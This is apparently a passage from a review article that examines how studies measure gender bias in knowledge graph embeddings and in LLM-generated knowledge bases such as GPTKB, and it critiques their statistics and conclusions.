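Bourli compared these results with the data by subtracting the share of all women who have an occupation from the share of all men who have it. This difference had a correlation of about 0.86 with the projections for TransH, but a slightly negative one for TransE. Bourli attributes the TransE result to the model's difficulty with relations that can have several values, such as a person with two occupations. The measure may be partly responsible, because it gives more weight to common occupations. Even if every bishop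 is a man, the difference for bishops is small because they are a tiny share of all men.

*Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) first compares the scores of Barack and Michelle Obama for each occupation. "Military commander" ranked among the 20 most female occupations, although Wikidata listed 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. Such comparisons depend too much on the two people chosen.

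They therefore nudged each person's vector slightly towards "male" and away from "female", recorded how the score for each occupation changed, and averaged the changes over everyone in the knowledge base. "Banker" (0.121) and "engineer" (0.103) were among the occupations that gained most. Nudges in the opposite direction favoured "nun" (0.174) and "nurse" (0.108). The results broadly followed the counts in Wikidata, with some exceptions. For example, "banker" scored as more male than "priest" (0.089), although women were 4% of the bankers and only 1% of the priests.

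For the version of TransE in that study, nudging and projection are the same measure. It scores a triple by the dot product of (person + relation) with the occupation, so a nudge of size α changes the score by

α (male − female) · occupation

The person's own vector drops out, leaving the occupation's projection onto the gender line multiplied by a constant. The two measures can differ for other methods, including the distance-based TransE that Bourli used.

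In *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021) applied nudging to four embedding methods trained on part of Freebase to compare how much gender, nationality and language affected predicted professions. Gender had the largest effect with TransE and DistMult, the second largest with RotatE and the smallest with ComplEx. A ranking by this measure may therefore depend more on the embedding method than on the knowledge base.

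Their other two measures compare the predictions of a classifier that guesses professions from people's vectors. Nationality ranked first on both measures with all four methods. One measure adds up departures from demographic parity across professions, so an accurate classifier gets a high score if the data are skewed. Keidar and colleagues describe the other as a comparison of precision, but their formula compares recall. The gender gap on that measure was small, between 0.008 and 0.037.

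The choice of method also matters. *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023) ranked occupations by gender in Wikidata records from 13 regions and found very little overlap between the TransE and ComplEx rankings. *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compared TransE's errors on women and men with the same occupation in Freebase. Errors were larger for female soldiers and male nurses, as one would expect, but also for male animators, even though they outnumbered female animators by 1,342 to 235.

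### A test on 21 regions

Das and Soni (2025) tested predictions directly in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*. They grouped people in Wikidata by citizenship into 20 countries and the Arabian Peninsula, and kept occupations with at least two women and two men in a region. For each occupation, they hid the triple recording it for half of the people who had it, keeping the ratio of women to men the same. They then trained four embedding methods on the remaining data.

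A classifier took the vectors for a person, the relation and an occupation, and predicted whether the person had that occupation. Half of the cases were hidden true triples, and half involved people without the occupation. Recall is the share of true triples that the classifier labelled as true, and the false positive rate is the share of the other cases that it labelled as true. The table gives averages over all occupations and regions.

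| Method | Recall, men | Recall, women | False positives, men | False positives, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 90% | 86% | 15% | 16% |
| DistMult | 84% | 83% | 17% | 20% |
| CompGCN | 85% | 85% | 13% | 13% |
| GeKC | 90% | 81% | 7% | 7% |

The recall gap ranges from zero to nine points. If women were 20% of the people with an occupation, the GeKC gap would lower their share of the correct predictions to 18.4%. False predictions would be a bigger problem in practice. A person has only a few of the thousands of possible occupations, so even a 7% false positive rate would give everyone dozens of wrong ones.

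Das and Soni call an occupation male-biased if recall for men exceeds recall for women by more than a cut-off, or if recall is equal and men have more false positives. In France, Germany and Spain, the male-biased occupations included engineer, economist and professor, and the female-biased ones included volleyball player, alpine skier and blogger. In the United States, real estate broker was male-biased and pornographic actor was female-biased. Film actor and artist were neutral in several countries, including Brazil and Canada.

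These labels are unreliable for less common occupations. If a country has 80 male and 20 female economists, the method hides the occupation of 40 men and 10 women and uses a fifth of those for testing, about eight men and two women. Recall for women can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single prediction can decide the label. The paper gives no margins of error for individual occupations.

Das and Soni also conclude that the biases neatly divide the Global North from the Global South. They counted each region's occupations in each category of bias, then grouped regions with similar counts. With all four methods, seven countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, were in the northern group, and six regions, including India, Egypt and Nigeria, were in the southern one. The other eight moved between groups depending on the method. With GeKC, for example, Spain, Russia and New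 Zealand were in the southern group.

Some of this division may reflect how much data Wikidata has on each region. A country with more recorded occupations has higher counts in every category, and the paper does not mention correcting for this. The United States and Germany could be grouped together because both have many records, even if gender affects their predictions differently.

The paper also lists occupations with opposite gender biases in the North and the South, and relates them to the jobs women and men do there. For instance, it suggests that men in the North and women in the South tend towards work such as business and photography. But higher recall for women photographers does not mean that more photographers are women. With TransE, the paper also lists "businessperson", "photographer" and "physician" both as male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South, and as the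 reverse.

### Predictions compared with the data

Most of these studies show that the vectors link gender to occupation, but do not test whether the link is stronger than in the data. A nudging score of 0.121 for bankers cannot be converted to a percentage. Das and Soni compare recall for women and men, which is a fair test of accuracy, but they do not compare women's share of the predictions with their share of the records.

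Radstok and colleagues used two models to predict the 100 people most likely to have each of ten occupations, based on small parts of Wikidata and DBpedia.

| Occupation | Women in the data | Women in TransE's top 100 | Women in DistMult's top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician (Wikidata) | 13.4% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Writer (Wikidata) | 24.8% | 25.3% | 28.0% |
| Actor (Wikidata) | 57.1% | 61.6% | 50.0% |
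| Footballer (Wikidata) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Physicist (Wikidata) | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Officeholder (DBpedia) | 9.1% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Royalty (DBpedia) | 29.2% | 40.0% | 32.0% |
| Scientist (DBpedia) | 2.7% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Athlete (DBpedia) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sports manager (DBpedia) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Women's share was usually a little higher in the predictions than in the data, and Radstok and colleagues call the models less biased. With only 100 predictions per occupation, chance could explain most of the differences. The results are better evidence that the models do not strongly amplify bias than that they reduce it. Radstok and colleagues do not report whether the top 100 excluded people whose occupation was already in the training data.

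Bourli made a similar comparison for the five most male and the five most female occupations and concluded that embeddings often amplify bias. But in the top 100 predictions, the favoured gender exceeded its expected share only slightly. With TransE, the excess was 3.6 percentage points for male occupations and 0.4 for female ones, and with TransH it was less than one point for both. The top ten predictions show larger effects, up to 16 points, but ten predictions for each of five occupations is only 50 in total, so 16 points is eight people.

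Kraft and Usbeck cite Bourli and Pitoura as evidence that embeddings amplify bias, and describe that study as the only one to compare a model with the original frequencies. They overlook the comparison by Radstok and colleagues, which provides evidence against amplification. Together, the two sets of results suggest that these models mostly inherit the gender gaps in occupations from their data.

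### Accurate records and bad guesses

A program can still amplify a gender gap when it turns scores into facts. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have no recorded occupation, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men are engineers while the rest are teachers. A program that uses these rates to pick the more likely occupation for each person will record every man as an engineer and every woman as a teacher. It will be correct for 60% of the people, but it will widen the gap from 20 percentage points to 100 and mislabel all 40 women engineers.

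If the program ignored gender, it would be right in only 50% of cases. Here gender helps predict occupation, so a fairer rule is less accurate. The program could avoid both unfair and inaccurate guesses by leaving the occupation blank until somebody finds a source.

Researchers disagree, in part, about what a knowledge base is for. Radstok and colleagues see the problem in the data and want an expert to make the data representative for the intended use. Fisher and colleagues reply, in effect, that one cannot equalise the numbers of male and female US presidents by inventing women who held the office. Kraft and Usbeck consider even accurate knowledge bases unfit for inferring people's attributes. Their view seems right for individual biographies, because a correct average does not show what a particular woman did.

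Keidar and colleagues think that whether to remove gender bias depends on the task. They would remove it from a system that answers questions about historical figures, but might keep gender in medical data, where it can help with a diagnosis.

### Removing gender from the vectors

Bourli subtracted the gender projection from each occupation's vector, much as Gaut and colleagues did with word vectors. For the 40 most gendered occupations, removing the whole projection reduced the share of right answers ranked in the top ten from 76% to 71% with TransE and from 79% to 77% with TransH. Removing half the projection reduced it by one or two points.

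The projection is zero afterwards by design, but other facts can still reveal gender. Keidar and colleagues found that predicted professions in Wikidata varied strongly with people's given names, most of which indicate gender.

In *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020) instead trained people's vectors to be neutral from the start and restored the sensitive information only for approved uses. Their vectors were almost as accurate as ordinary ones at predicting triples. According to Kraft and Usbeck, though, the method did not fully remove the bias, probably because related facts still revealed the sensitive information. Kraft and Usbeck also describe a filter trained against a second network that predicts gender. The filter reduced that network's accuracy almost to chance without making occupations harder to predict. Radstok and colleagues object that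 a stronger model might still recover information that a weaker one cannot.

Radstok and colleagues instead changed the data, increasing the number of women in their Wikidata sample from 717 to 3,610, which made women 49.5% of the footballers. Women then made up 50% of DistMult's top 100 footballers but 92% of TransE's. TransE's share may be higher because the researchers deliberately added women with many kinds of recorded facts, who may have been easier for the model to place.

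### Whether predictions become records

There is no clear evidence that Wikidata or any other large knowledge base adds link predictions as facts. The studies test models on copies of the data. Wikidata's editors declined an automatic import of Freebase, even though its facts were not predictions.

Wrong triples can spread quickly once they enter a knowledge base. In 2018 a Wikidata user's script, which copied facts from Wikipedia, wrongly recorded that the comics writer Stan Lee had died. Radstok and colleagues think this is probably why Google's and Apple's assistants reported his death.

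Predictions could also keep correct facts out of a knowledge base. Fisher and colleagues mention fact checking, in which a program scores a new triple before adding it. If an extraction system correctly finds that a woman is a politician, a low score could block the triple. Recall would then fall for women in mostly male occupations, even if extraction had worked equally well for women and men.

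## Knowledge bases drawn from a language model's memory

A large language model learns many facts from its training text and can output them without consulting a source. GPTKB v1.5 is a knowledge base made entirely from such output. A 2025 audit found more women than men among its entries with a stated gender, the reverse of the biography gap in Wikipedia and Wikidata.

The model produces facts about a person from memory, without being given a text as the extraction systems in earlier sections were, and its developer has not published the training text. Nobody can therefore measure recall against a source or establish whether the model inherits, amplifies or reduces a gap. The audit could only compare the resulting knowledge base with other databases.

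### How the knowledge base was made

The program started from a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, *GPTKB v1.5*, 2025). It prompted OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 for facts about Bush in the form of triples. The model then sorted the objects of those triples into named entities, such as universities, and other values, such as dates. Each new entity became the subject of another prompt. For example, if a prompt about Marta Lindqvist returned (Marta Lindqvist, spouse, Jonas Ek), the program would next prompt the model about Ek.

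The program stopped ten layers out from Bush, after 18 days and $14,136 in fees. It then merged relations with similar names, reducing them from 936,000 to 381,000, and merged similar entity types in the same way. The resulting knowledge base has 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities, of which about 1.2 million are people.

A person can enter this knowledge base only if their name appears in one of the model's answers about something else. Men's Wikipedia articles link to women's less often than expected by chance. If GPT-4.1's answers about men follow the same pattern, fewer women will enter the knowledge base.

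Many marriages appear on only one partner's record. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that only 16% of the "spouse" triples had a counterpart in the other direction. When they asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right spouse in 9% of cases, no answer in 13% and a wrong answer in 78%. They do not report whether wives' or husbands' records more often lack the spouse.

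### What the audit found

Ghosh and colleagues counted about 196,000 triples with the gender "female" and 168,000 with "male", or 1.16 women for each man. They compare this with a ratio of about 0.2 for Wikidata, but that figure comes from Yunus and colleagues, who counted English Wikipedia biographies and used Wikidata only to look up each person's gender. Wikidata's own ratio was about 0.35 in mid-2024, so the contrast is still large but smaller than the audit suggests.

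The count also includes fictional characters, among whom there are 0.68 women per man. Real people fall under two types that the merging step did not combine. The ratio is 1.31 for entities of type "person" and 0.88 for the much smaller type "human".

The ratio of women to men varies widely by occupation. It is 39.5 for nurses (roughly 1,500 women and 40 men) and 0.38 for software engineers (roughly 190 women and 500 men). It is 0.31 for footballers and 3.12 for politicians. For actors it is only 0.03, because the model gave more than 11,000 women the occupation "actress" instead.

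An automated check of 1,000 of the triples, chosen at random, against web search results rated 75.5% as true, 5% as plausible and 19.5% as false. A manual check of 100 found a similar share to be true. The audit has no separate accuracy figures for women and men, so facts about one group could be wrong more often.

### The people without a stated gender

About 22% of the people in GPTKB v1.5 have a stated gender, including about 12% who are recorded as women. The other 78% could be of any gender, so on these figures alone women could make up anywhere from about 12% to 90% of the total.

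GPT-4.1 may simply have mentioned gender more often for women. The ratio in the audit is the product of two others:

stated women / stated men = (all women / all men) × (share of women with a stated gender / share of men with a stated gender)

Suppose a knowledge base covers 200 women and 800 men, and states the gender of 58% of the women and 12.5% of the men. That gives 116 women and 100 men with a stated gender, which matches the audit's ratio of 1.16. Overall, 21.6% of the people have a stated gender, close to the audit's 22%. A knowledge base with Wikipedia's biography gap could therefore produce both of the audit's figures.

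The program's standard request, which Giordano and Razniewski (2025) reprint in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, requires at least one triple giving the entity's type but does not mention gender. The model therefore adds gender only when it produces that fact unprompted. It may do so more often for women because of reporting bias, people's tendency to mention what seems unusual. Ghosh and colleagues observe that gender tends to appear where it is relevant to a person's fame, but they still interpret the ratio as a sign of "active gender debiasing", meaning that OpenAI trained the model to counter bias.

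The figures for politicians are hard to explain without selective mention. Women were 13.4% of the politicians in the part of Wikidata that Radstok and colleagues used. It is unlikely that GPT-4.1 can produce the names of three times as many women as men in politics. Much more likely, its output seldom includes a male politician's gender.

More direct evidence comes from the first GPTKB, which used the smaller model GPT-4o-mini. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports about 15,000 female and 8,000 male gender values, a female-to-male ratio of 1.9. But software that guessed gender from first names classed 47% of the names as male and 37% as female, a ratio of 0.79. If the guesses are roughly right, the model stated gender about 2.4 times as often for women as for men.

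If GPT-4.1 did so to the same degree, its ratio of 1.16 would correspond to about one woman for every two men. This estimate is rough because the two models may differ. The name test may also have counted distinct names rather than people, which would overstate women's share because girls' names are more varied than boys' in American records. Even so, selective mention probably explains why women outnumber men in the stated genders. It may not explain the whole difference from Wikipedia, since 0.79 is far above Wikipedia's ratio of about 0.26.

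The contrast between occupations is more reliable than the overall ratio. If the model outputs a person's gender more often for women than for men, by the same factor in every occupation, that factor raises the ratios for nurses and software engineers equally, and the nurses' ratio remains about 100 times the software engineers'. The true ratio for software engineers would then be lower than 0.38, or about 0.08 with the factor from the invented example. The contrast would be misleading only if the factor differed greatly between occupations.

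### Other explanations and how to test them

Training meant to reduce bias could still have had some effect. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.1 to name women more often when it lists, say, notable scientists, and the program would then have queried it about those women. Of the nationalities with more women than men, 43% belong to English-speaking countries. Ghosh and colleagues see this as further support for the explanation, although 43% is a minority. A better test would be to run the same program on an open model before and after the training stage meant to reduce bias.

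The choice of starting point seems less important. Giordano and Razniewski used GPT-4.1-mini to build small knowledge bases about ancient Babylon. Ten runs from different starting points produced an average of 1,683 entities, compared with 1,670 for ten runs from the same one. Either way, two runs shared about a third of their combined entities. Changing the model or the language made a much bigger difference. However, they did not look at gender. Their runs could also exhaust a narrow topic, whereas the program for GPTKB v1.5 stopped while it was still finding new entities. If women tend to appear closer to Bush than men do, or further away, the stopping point would affect the gender ratio. GPTKB v1.5 records each entity's layer, so researchers could check this without a new run.

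The model also invents people. Web searches could not verify 11.3% of the sampled entities, though some of these may be real but obscure. Invented people alone probably don't explain the ratio. Even if 11.3% of the people with a stated gender were invented and all of those were women, removing them would lower the ratio only from 1.16 to 0.92.

Some people appear twice under different names. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that such duplicates inflate the number of entities by at least 2%. Women who changed their surnames when they married could be over-represented among the people listed twice.

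Researchers could test several of these explanations at once by matching people to Wikidata. About 43% of the sampled entities in GPTKB v1.5 have a Wikidata record, and most records of people include a gender. Researchers could count the women and men among the matched people and compare how often GPT-4.1 output a gender for each group. Matching would also exclude most invented people, but it would miss real people who aren't in Wikidata, among whom the share of women may differ. Guessing gender from first names would cover many of them, but it is less reliable for names that both women and men use, and it doesn't distinguish real people from invented ones.

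Another approach starts from a list of real people whose gender is known. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) reports how often two older OpenAI models failed to recall such people. The table gives the results with the models' randomness set to zero.

| Group | GPT-3.5, women missed | GPT-3.5, men missed | GPT-4, women missed | GPT-4, men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
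| Actors | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel Prize winners | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Entrepreneurs | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |

GPT-3.5 did worse on women among actors and worse on men among Nobel laureates. Both gaps were much smaller with GPT-4. These results do not suggest a general tendency to do worse on women, but they cover only three groups of well-documented people.

### Newer models

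*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports about 70,000 male and 34,000 female entries in GPTKB 2.0, which was built from GPT-5.1. The imbalance is the opposite of that in the knowledge base built from GPT-4.1.

| Version | Model | Entities | Stated female | Stated male | Women per man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 15,000 | 8,000 | 1.9 |
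| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 196,000 | 168,000 | 1.16 |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 34,000 | 70,000 | 0.49 |

The change does not show that GPT-5.1 recalls fewer women, because other differences in the new version could also have changed the ratio. It used a different request, gave each entity a description to distinguish people with the same name, and stopped at a much smaller size. The last two versions had similar numbers of gender values, 6.0 and 6.5 per 100 entities, so GPT-5.1 does not seem to have started stating gender for everyone. Hu and colleagues call the result a clear gender bias, but it has the same weakness as the earlier one, because they do not report how many people have no stated gender.

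Accuracy has improved. In a manual check of 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0, 94.5% were true. The model also wrote a description of each entity, which makes the triples easier to check. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report in *GPTKB 2.0*, a paper about the database's website, that an automated judge rated 92.8% of triples as true with the descriptions and 80% without them. The site has a public query page, so anyone could repeat the gender count and include people without a stated gender.

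*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) points out that each of the three large knowledge bases comes from a single run with one main model, one starting point and one language. Nobody therefore knows how much the gender ratio would vary by chance between runs. The paper's software lets users build smaller knowledge bases on a chosen topic with a chosen model, such as one about San Francisco from GPT-6-Luna. Repeated runs on a topic such as bridge engineering, with several models, would be a cheap way to measure the variation.

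### Encyclopedias written by language models

Language models can also write whole articles from memory. Three models wrote about 1.3 million such articles for *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026). Saeed and Razniewski gave all three models Vannevar Bush as the starting subject and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each. Only 7.3% of the combined subjects appeared in all three collections, so a gender count for one model may be a poor guide to the count for another.

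LLMpedia could have a very different gender gap in its biographies from Wikipedia's, because 43% of a sample of its subjects had no Wikipedia article. But the paper's main results do not include a count of women and men. Saeed and Razniewski instead cite GPTKB v1.5 as having more women than Wikipedia and attribute this to debiasing, but they do not mention that most people in GPTKB v1.5 have no stated gender.

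Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, seems to stay much closer to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study of political neutrality, cites earlier research that called Grokipedia a "synthetic derivative" of Wikipedia with longer articles. If Grokipedia also took its choice of subjects from Wikipedia, it would inherit the biography gap, and its rewriting could change only the description gap. The research that the study reviews mainly covers similarity to Wikipedia, citation quality and political slant. No audit from 2026 appears to have counted the women and men in a machine-written encyclopedia.
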